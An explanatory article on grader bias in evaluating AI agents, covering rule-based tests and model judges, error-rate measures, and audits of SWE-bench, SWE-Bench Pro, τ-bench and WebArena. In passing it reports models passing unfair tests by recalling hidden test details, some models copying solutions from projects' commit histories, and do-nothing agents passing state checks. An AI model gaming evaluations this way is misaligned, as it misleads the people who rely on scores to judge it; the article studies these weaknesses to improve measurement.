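# Grader bias in model-based and rule-based evaluation of agent outputs

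## How agents' work is graded and what grader bias is

Grader bias is systematic error in automatic judgments of whether an AI agent has done its task. An agent is a language model together with the tools and software that let it act, such as by editing code, filling in web forms or issuing refunds. Developers measure agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and count the successes. Reading every attempt would take people too long, so a program called a grader usually decides which attempts succeeded. The grader may be a fixed rule, such as a suite of software tests, or a second language model acting as judge. Either kind can err repeatedly in the same direction, which biases the benchmark score.

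Teams use these scores to decide whether a new agent version (a changed model, setting or piece of software) should replace the old one. Of the deployed agent systems covered in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 51.6% use a language model as a judge and 74.2% involve people in the evaluation.

### One task from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both sums. A second language model plays the customer from written instructions that the agent never sees. The agent has tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a policy document that allows one return or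 exchange per delivered order. If all goes well, it looks up the order, quotes the savings and files a return for the bottle. The run ends when the simulated customer ends the conversation. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one attempt with all its messages, actions and results.

The grader now makes two checks. It compares the final database with the one that the correct action would have produced, in which the only change is a return for that order, item and credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04", the price of the bottle, and "41.64", the other saving. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies the two scores, so the agent must pass both checks. The benchmark score is the average of these products over all tasks. The retail part has 115 tasks, and GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored about 61% on it.

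Yao and colleagues note that, under their own rule, an agent could file the return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which the policy forbids, and still earn the full mark. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, treat any such score as the output of a pipeline in which someone writes the task, software records the run, a grader turns the record into a verdict, and a report averages the verdicts. A broken website or an impossible task can therefore look like a failure of the agent. Grader error is the error introduced when the grader turns the record into a verdict.

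### Graders that apply a rule

One kind of rule-based grading compares final states, as τ-bench does. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, does this for the files and settings of a virtual computer after the agent stops, and WorkArena does it for records in business software. Text matching is simpler. AssistantBench, for example, compares an agent's answer to a question about the open web with a stored reference answer.

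Rule-based graders for code usually run tests that the agent has not seen. In SWE-bench, as Epoch AI describes it, the agent receives a bug report and a real code repository from before the bug was fixed, and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and should now succeed, while the pass-to-pass tests already succeeded and must still do so. The patch is accepted only if every test in both groups succeeds.

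Rules are fast, cheap and reproducible, and when one grades incorrectly, an engineer can usually find the line responsible. But the tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Yao and colleagues had to word every customer instruction so that only one final database could be correct, which took repeated trial runs and rewording. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and inspected every task with a low success rate. They describe this as accepting slow annotation in exchange for fast grading. Even then, a rule can reject a valid solution that its writer didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this brittleness as the main weakness of code-based graders.

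### Graders that use a judge

String matching can't determine whether an agent explained a refund clearly. Developers use a judge for work like this and for new tasks that have no written rules. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the run and returns a verdict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gave judges the user's goal, the web agent's actions and stated reasoning, and the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). More input did not always help. A judge built on GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with both the screenshot and the tree than with the screenshot alone. Judges can also be given much less than a whole run. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), judges of SWE-bench patches saw only the repository's name, the bug report and the patch, and could not run the code.

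A rubric breaks the verdict into stated criteria. In Anthropic's example of a refund to a frustrated customer, the criteria are whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. A state check also confirms that the refund went through. Anthropic advises using a separate judge call for each criterion and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough evidence. A rubric makes the verdict easier to inspect, but someone has to write it, and vague wording produces inconsistent grades.

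A judge with tools can inspect the results of an agent's work directly. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored databases, file systems and office documents to the state in which an agent had left them and let the judge examine them; for search tasks, the judge could search the web. Over 516 labelled runs, tools raised the F1 score (a 0–100 average of precision and recall, both defined below) from 59 to 72 for a GPT-5 mini judge and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These gains are large, but many verdicts were still wrong. Judging with tools also costs more. Each office-software run needed its own cloud machine, and budget limited the main comparison to those two models. A later survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), finds that the gains from such judges are uneven on preference benchmarks and lists cost and reliability as open problems.

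Every judge needs one or more model calls per verdict, may give the same run different verdicts on different days, and needs calibration against human experts before anyone can trust it. Anthropic prefers to grade with fixed code where possible, to use a judge where necessary, and to use people sparingly, to check the other two.

### The error rates on 200 runs

A grader can pass a failed run, which is a false acceptance, or fail a successful run, which is a false rejection. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a false acceptance in τ-bench. A customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database correct, so it passes. Lù and colleagues found a false rejection in WebArena, where a rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence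 naming the park.

Suppose an agent makes 200 runs, of which 100 succeed, and a grader sorts them like this:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 85 | 15 (false rejections) | 100 |
| Run failed | 30 (false acceptances) | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 115 | 85 | 200 |

The grader accepts 115 runs, so the reported success rate is 57.5%, while the true rate is 50%. The 15 false rejections offset half of the 30 false acceptances, so the score makes the grader look more accurate than it is. The next table defines the usual measures using these counts. Its last column shows the same grader's results for a weaker agent that succeeds in 20 of 200 runs.

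| Measure | Definition | 100 successes | 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity | accepted successes ÷ all successes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | accepted failures ÷ all failures | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Youden index (J) | TPR − FPR | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Precision | accepted successes ÷ all accepted runs | 74% | 24% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance (see below) | 0.55 | 0.26 |
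| Reported success rate | accepted runs ÷ all runs | 57.5% | 35.5% |

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance. In the first case the grader agrees with the truth on 155 runs, or 77.5%. Two raters who judged independently, one accepting 57.5% of runs and the other 50%, would agree on half of them by chance. Kappa is the grader's agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (77.5 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.55. It equals J here only because exactly half the runs succeeded.

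The grader behaves identically in both columns, yet its precision collapses and its kappa halves, because failures now outnumber successes nine to one and supply most of the accepted runs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing between judges on exactly this ground: it stays put when the mix of successes and failures changes, provided that the two underlying rates do. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot tell success from failure. It also links the true rate to the reported one:

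reported rate = FPR + J × true rate

With the rates above, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.575. This grader overstates success rates below two thirds and understates those above it, so the direction of its bias depends on the agent's true success rate. An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time would score 79.5%. Because the formula multiplies the true rate by J, the measured difference between two agents is also smaller than the true difference, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both.

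Graders vary widely on these measures. Lù and colleagues compared graders with expert labels on web tasks. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so most of the runs they accepted were successes, but they missed nearly half of all successes. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Using the same runs, Li calculated that this judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent. Although these false-positive rates are fairly low, about three in ten of the judge's acceptances were wrong, because most runs in the collection had failed. The judges in Li's study did far worse on SWE-bench patches, where their median false-positive rates across 35 agents were 40%, 66% and 66%, so the imaginary grader in the table is better than some real ones.

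### Noise, bias and the wrong target

Scores also vary for reasons other than bias. Agents' results change from run to run. GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a given task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. Judges' verdicts change too. When Li submitted the same patches to the same three judges a second time, the new verdict matched the old one in 88.5% to 92.4% of cases.

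More runs average out this kind of variation in a score. The reported 57.5% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with 200 independent runs and 0.35 with 20,000, but the extra runs don't reduce the 7.5-point gap between 57.5% and the true value. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations. One cause of the low score was a rule that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks, and a switch to less restrictive software around the model. Repeating the original test would only have confirmed the 42%, though the software change makes it impossible to tell how much of the increase came from fixing the grader.

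Random errors in grading individual runs can still bias the overall success rate. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and a grader gets one verdict in ten wrong by chance, the reported success rate averages 82%, because there are nine times as many successes to misgrade as failures. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts on each run would correct most of this bias if the errors were independent, but would not help where the same feature of a run misleads the grader every time.

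Some graders accurately measure the wrong thing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of the benchmark, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not read the result as evidence of a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The tests may also have worked correctly, since a patch can pass every test and still be code that a project does not want.

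A grader can also be stricter than the reference. τ-bench's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the database check does not test for this. In Li's study, a judge built on GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the database check had passed, and this rule was among the stated reasons in 31.7% of them. The rejections are false when measured against the database, though many may be correct under the written policy. Someone has to decide what counts as success in such cases, because better accuracy will not settle them.

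### Why a reference label is needed, and what it is worth

A grader's error rates cannot be calculated from its verdicts alone. A count of 115 acceptances in 200 runs could come from the flawed grader above or from a perfect grader judging an agent that succeeds 57.5% of the time. Telling them apart requires a reference label for each run, which is a verdict from another source that is treated as correct. Lù and colleagues had six experts in web agents review screenshots, actions and reasoning, and discuss the ambiguous cases. Li used those labels for web tasks, test results for code and database states for customer service.

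Li calls the test results and database states reference standards, "not ground truth", and they can indeed be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Shi and colleagues checked by hand every label that OSWorld's scripts gave to office tasks, because the scripts could miss details and unusual cases. Experts also disagree with each other. Two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the web runs they both labelled.

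These mistakes are most common where they most distort an estimate of grader error. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of patches with access to the maintainers' own fix but not to the test outcomes or the judges' verdicts. It disputed about 3% of the test labels where the judges and the tests had agreed, 23% where a patch failed the tests but most judges accepted it, and 49% where a patch passed the tests but most judges rejected it. GPT-5.5 is also fallible and may share blind spots with the other judges, so these figures do not measure the tests' true error rate. They do suggest that a disagreement between grader and reference is weak evidence about which of them is wrong. If six of the 30 false acceptances in the 200-run table were actually correct, the agent's true success rate would rise from 50% to 53% and the grader's false-positive rate would fall from 30% to 26%,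 even though none of the grader's verdicts had changed.

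## Rule-based graders that reject correct work

A fixed rule rejects correct work when it checks for something the task doesn't require. This usually happens because whoever writes the rule starts from one known solution and turns its incidental features into requirements.

### Text matching on web tasks

The simplest case is a rule that compares text. Lù and colleagues found one that rejected a full-sentence answer because the answer key was only "Acadia National Park". The rule comes from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of shopping, forum, mapping and software-development sites.

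*WebArena* (2023) defines three ways of comparing an answer with its key. Exact matching accepts only identical text, and the designers intended it for answers in a standard format. A looser rule checks for required phrases anywhere in the answer. The third method uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same, so that "2h58min" can match "2 hour 58 minutes". *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent of that name, counts 45 WebArena tasks that use exact matching and 176 that use the required-phrase rule.

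Exact matching would do little harm if the question said "reply with the name only", because ignoring a stated format would be a real failure. *WebArena Verified* takes roughly this approach. It audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, required answers in a structured format and wrote comparisons that allow for different spellings of the same value. *Surfer 2* replaced the text rules with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected 71 tasks that had wrong labels. Scores under either repair are not comparable with scores under the original rules.

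In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on a 165-task version of the benchmark and reviewed every run that the original rules had failed. They reversed a verdict only where the site's records, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request, and did not count the agent's own claim to have finished. The review recovered between 9 and 14 successes per configuration and raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The rules had therefore rejected 16% to 25% of the successful runs, a high error rate, but lower than in Lù and colleagues' collection, where the rules passed only 55.9% of successes. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, changes to a site that the rule missed, and correct results followed by a closing action that the rule could not handle. Gan and colleagues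 did not re-examine the runs that the rules had passed, so their corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

The rules missed different numbers of successes in different configurations, which distorted comparisons between them. With a limit of 15 actions per task, the agent originally scored 49 successes both with and without written guidance on how to use the sites. After the review, it had 61 with guidance and 58 without. With a limit of 25 actions, guidance appeared to add eight successes before the review and six after it. The corrected differences are too small to be statistically significant, so they don't establish that guidance helps.

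Rules that inspect a final state make the same kind of mistake. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 16 of them, or 10.7%, had succeeded. Five of the 16 were among 23 WebArena runs and were marked wrong because of text matching. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. Eight more were among 57 OSWorld runs, where the grading scripts missed valid solutions that took a different path. They found no such errors in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software.

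These figures are shares of failing verdicts. Measured the same way, the figures from Gan and colleagues are 8% to 11%. The samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. The shares may also depend on what the reviewers can see. When Dong and colleagues withheld screenshots from the two language models that helped to label the runs, the number of false rejections found fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

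### Hidden tests for code fixes

Fair tests are harder to write for software, because many different pieces of code can do the same job. SWE-bench takes its fail-to-pass tests, which check the behaviour that a fix should add, from the pull request in which a human developer submitted the original fix. Developers write such tests to check one particular change, and have no reason to allow for others that would have worked.

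In the task pylint-4551, the tests can reject a correct fix. A user asks that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, although that name does not appear in the bug report. If an agent corrects the diagrams but gives its function another name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls such tests narrow because they enforce one implementation.

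Tests can also check for work that the task description doesn't mention. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three problems in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The agent receives only one bug report, about the function missing zero as a root in certain equations, but the tests check all three fixes. OpenAI calls such tests "wide". Its models often fixed the reported problem and then failed on the other two.

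OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude tasks like these. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, it published an audit of the 138 problems in this set that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every reported fault. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems: narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8% and other faults in 5.1%.

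That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the engineers were right, this is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. A model can pass an unfair test every time if it guesses or remembers the missing detail.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate was lower, with 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems judged invalid. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading agents on the public leaderboard could solve, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for problems that only one or two of the five agents solved, the figure rises to 10%.

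Most of the gap between 10% and 16% comes from how many problems the reviewers rejected rather than which problems they reviewed. At a rate of 35%, OpenAI's 138 problems would have included 48 faulty ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain were not lenient either, and counted one problem as invalid because its report mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI probably found more faults because it had more reviewers per problem and rechecked a problem after a single objection. METR, in a sample it chose differently, found only one wrongly rejected issue in 27.

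Faults on this scale matter most when agents are strong. In the six months before the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, leaving 19.1% of the problems unsolved. If every agent had failed the 82 faulty problems, those problems would have accounted for 16.4 of the remaining 19.1 percentage points, and even a much better agent could have gained fewer than three points.

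### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

After that audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks also drawn from the history of real projects. Later in 2026, it withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

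The company first used an automated filter to check each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code so that they could run the tests and see whether the surrounding code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five software engineers judged each flagged task, first from the description, the tests and the original fix alone, then with the pipeline's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

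OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts are what the earlier audit called narrow and wide tests. Misleading prompts point the agent towards behaviour that the tests contradict. Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect, letting incomplete fixes pass because they check too little. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review chose it in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the totals fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks are unfair to a competent agent. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole benchmark and estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable.

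Unlike these audits, which counted faulty tasks, the start-up Datacurve counted faulty verdicts. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Judged against the model's decisions, the tests produced 24% false rejections and 8.5% false acceptances. In one case, the original fix had reorganised a private helper function. An agent solved the same problem by writing the logic directly into the main code, but it failed because the tests tried to import something that existed only in the original author's version.

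VentureBeat describes the 24% as the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, which conflicts with its report that about 32% of all verdicts were wrong. If the tests had rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. It can reach 32% only if both figures are shares of all runs. In that case, the tests understated the agents' average success rate by 15.5 points (24 minus 8.5) and rejected more than 24% of the successful runs. For example, if half of all runs passed the tests, the true success rate was 65.5%, and the tests rejected 37% of the successful runs.

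Datacurve checked the grader against a language model, with no human reviewers, so some of the apparent grader errors may be the model's mistakes. The 900 runs also cover only 30 tasks. If a quarter of the benchmark's tasks had unfair tests, a random sample of 30 would usually include 3 to 12 of them, and the measured error rate would vary with that number.

Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, on which the same procedure found only 1.1% false rejections and 0.3% false acceptances. DeepSWE's design gives reasons to expect fewer false rejections. According to Epoch AI, its tasks are written from scratch, and each is graded by a hand-written program that checks what the software does and ignores how the code is arranged. But the tests are not as good as those percentages suggest. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders,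 reports that 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors removed one block of its changes.

### Agents that already know the fix

An unfair test gives some agents an advantage over others. Nobody can deduce the name `get_annotation` from the pylint bug report. An agent can guess it, or its model can remember it, since the project is public and its code and tests were probably in the training data. If two agents repair the diagrams equally well, one can pass because its model memorised the original fix and uses the expected function name, while the other fails.

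OpenAI first noticed this in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks it had identified as almost impossible. The tests for django-14725 require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

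Suppose that 80 of 500 tasks have unfair tests, and that two agents each write correct fixes for 80% of the fair tasks and 80% of the unfair ones. The first agent has no memory of the original fixes, so it passes 336 of the 420 fair tasks and none of the unfair ones, and scores 67.2%. The second passes the same number of fair tasks, but it also passes 16 unfair ones because it remembers the details their tests require, and scores 70.4%. The 3.2-point difference is entirely grader error. The tests reject 16% of the first agent's correct fixes and 12% of the second's, which makes this a differential error, one whose rate depends on the agent.

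OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per task, and each model reproduced from memory the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the changed code with the correct line numbers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed task descriptions piece by piece to models that could not see the code, while human experts checked the replies for details that had not yet been revealed. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and reproduced parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

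Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code without changing what it did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise left success rates unchanged on tasks created after the models' release, so the drop seems to come from lost familiarity and not from harder tasks. But familiarity also helps agents find their way around a project, which accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions they took in the disguised projects. The drop therefore does not measure only the advantage of knowing the names that unfair tests require.

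The evidence for that advantage is thinner. OpenAI bases its conclusion on the 31 solved tasks and on cases like `edit_only`, and did not compare equally able models with and without exposure to the fixes. The scores on SWE-Bench Pro do show that models somehow pass unfair tests. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks. Removing the roughly 170 tasks that the agent review found broken for reasons other than low coverage leaves about 561, so roughly 26 or more passes must have come on tasks whose faults should have made them very hard to pass.

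Memorization may explain only part of this, because OpenAI found that contamination was much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Some passes may be lucky guesses, and the reviewers may have been too strict on some tasks. Agents can also look up the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

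Code tasks can be fixed in much the same way as the Acadia question, by either stating the requirement in the task or no longer testing for it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its tests' hidden requirements, audit results, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. In the made-up example, both agents would score 80%, their true success rate, on the 420 fair tasks.

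## Rule-based graders that accept wrong or incomplete work

A rule accepts bad work when it checks less than the task requires. This can happen when a rule that rejects correct work is loosened. WebArena's required-phrase rule allows extra words that exact matching would reject, but it doesn't check their meaning. If it had graded the Acadia question, it would have accepted the reply "It is not Acadia National Park". In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore advise accounting for negation when searching for a phrase. They estimate that loose matching, together with a judge whose accuracy nobody had checked, inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

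### Checks that see only part of the work

A software test misses faults that appear only on inputs it doesn't include. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the grader compares each program's output with that of a reference program on random numbers. The size and memory layout of the data stay the same, so a program that breaks on other sizes can still pass. Some functions also give the same answer for every input the test uses. One subtracts two from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always zero, and a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini write extra tests, checked them by hand and ran them on existing programs. They found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

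Rules that check only the final state miss errors in how the agent reached it. For example, τ-bench's database check passes a return that the agent filed without the customer's consent. These rules can also check too little of the state. A rule that checks only the file the agent had to edit will miss the deletion of another file, so Zhu and colleagues recommend also comparing the parts of the state that should not have changed.

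### The agent that does nothing

Comparing final states works worst when the correct outcome is no change. τ-bench deliberately includes impossible requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, to test whether the agent recognises and refuses them. An agent that never replies passes the refund task because it also leaves the state unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stops immediately. It scored 38% on the 50 airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, and 6% on the retail tasks.

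The rule correctly passes an agent that declines the refund for the right reason and fails one that wrongly pays it, so not every airline score is too high by the full 38%. But the rule can also pass agents that leave the database unchanged because they crashed, misunderstood the customer or gave up. If a team replaced the GPT-4o agent with a version whose software ended every conversation at the first message, the airline score would rise by three points.

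The benchmark has since changed, but the airline part probably still has this fault. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, released τ³-Bench with corrections from users and outside auditors. Its announcement mentions wrong expected actions, ambiguous tasks and tighter grading criteria, but not the do-nothing score. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring in two releases. In October 2025, airline and retail tasks used the database check and the search for required text. In March 2026, 112 of the 114 retail tasks were set to combine the database check with statements about the conversation for a judge to verify, though only 40 of those tasks had any statements. The airline tasks kept the old checks. Because the release also altered some tasks, a do-nothing agent might no longer score exactly 38%.

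The *Tau2* implementation in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of benchmarks, passes an airline agent only if it makes the right tool calls and a judge confirms that it met goals stated in words. The judge's check helps only if the goals require the agent to do something. An agent that says nothing would meet the goal "does not issue a refund" but not "explains why the ticket is non-refundable".

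Much of the repair work on τ-bench addresses other faults. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and offers a version without those tasks. *SABER* (2025) corrected similar faults and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. In some retail tasks, for example, the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. Faults like these mostly lower scores, so removing them does not stop a silent agent from passing.

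*AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids the problem by design. It pairs each task an agent should carry out with one it should decline, and reports the share of pairs in which the agent gets both right. An agent that always refuses passes half of the tasks but none of the pairs. When a task calls for a change to the environment, an agent also gets no credit for declining if it merely leaves everything alone. A judge must find that it openly refused or asked for clarification. For benchmarks without such pairs, running an agent that does nothing is a simple routine check.

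### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

An agent that submits no code changes scores zero on SWE-bench, because the fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code. The benchmark's tests still accept some bad patches because they cover too little, a fault OpenAI also found in SWE-Bench Pro and called low coverage. Two groups have measured how often this happens by running further tests on patches that had already passed.

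*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the original human fix and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had missed something. One task was to make seaborn, a charting library, handle missing values when fitting a curve to two variables. In the original test, both variables were missing values in the same rows. A patch by an IBM agent dropped the missing values from each variable separately and raised an error if the resulting lists differed in length. It passed the original test but would fail whenever a row was missing a value for only one variable.

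Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. On those tasks, new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed in Verified (15.7%) and 170 of the 599 in Lite (28.4%). They also repaired the code that reads the test logs. Together, the two changes reclassified 345 patches as failures, 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite, and changed 11 of 45 ranks on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent had led devlo's by 55.0% to 54.2%, but seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's turned out to be wrong, which left both at 53.6%.

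The ranks moved because many agents were only a few tasks apart. The 169 patches average fewer than four per agent across 45 agents, or about 0.75 percentage points each. The count is a minimum, because a generated test exposes a wrong patch only if it includes an input that makes the patch fail.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took three agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's existing test files, ignoring failures that concerned only coding conventions. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. One had changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, so the existing decoding function could no longer read it.

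The researchers then looked for faults that the projects' own tests also miss. They had GPT-4o mini write tests that would pass on either the agent's patch or the human's and fail on the other. It produced such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one of these cases, the algebra library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human's patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false report but also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

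| Agent | Reported score | After running all the project's tests | Without any patch shown to behave differently from the human fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column removes some good patches, because a patch can behave differently without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the bug reports did not specify which behaviour the user wanted. Counting only the clear errors, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over six points. If the 51 undecided patches were all wrong too, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong.

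Both groups examined the same OpenHands submission, which had solved 265 tasks. Yu and colleagues' changes lowered its score from 53.0% to 51.8%, and running all the existing tests lowered it to 49.2%. Running the existing tests, the cheaper method, caught 19 wrong patches, while Yu and colleagues' changes caught six. But it only reduced LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 6.4. The lead would fall to 2.2 points if every patch that behaved differently were wrong, but the bug reports are too vague to determine how much of that larger drop is real.

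### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published the study in which maintainers declined about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The four active maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, with two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 issues, or 19% of the benchmark. The agents ran on five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged.

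METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, although they may have recognised an agent's style or remembered a human fix. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, and either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook any lack of new tests, because nobody had told the agents to write them.

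The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR treats the rejections of the rest as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

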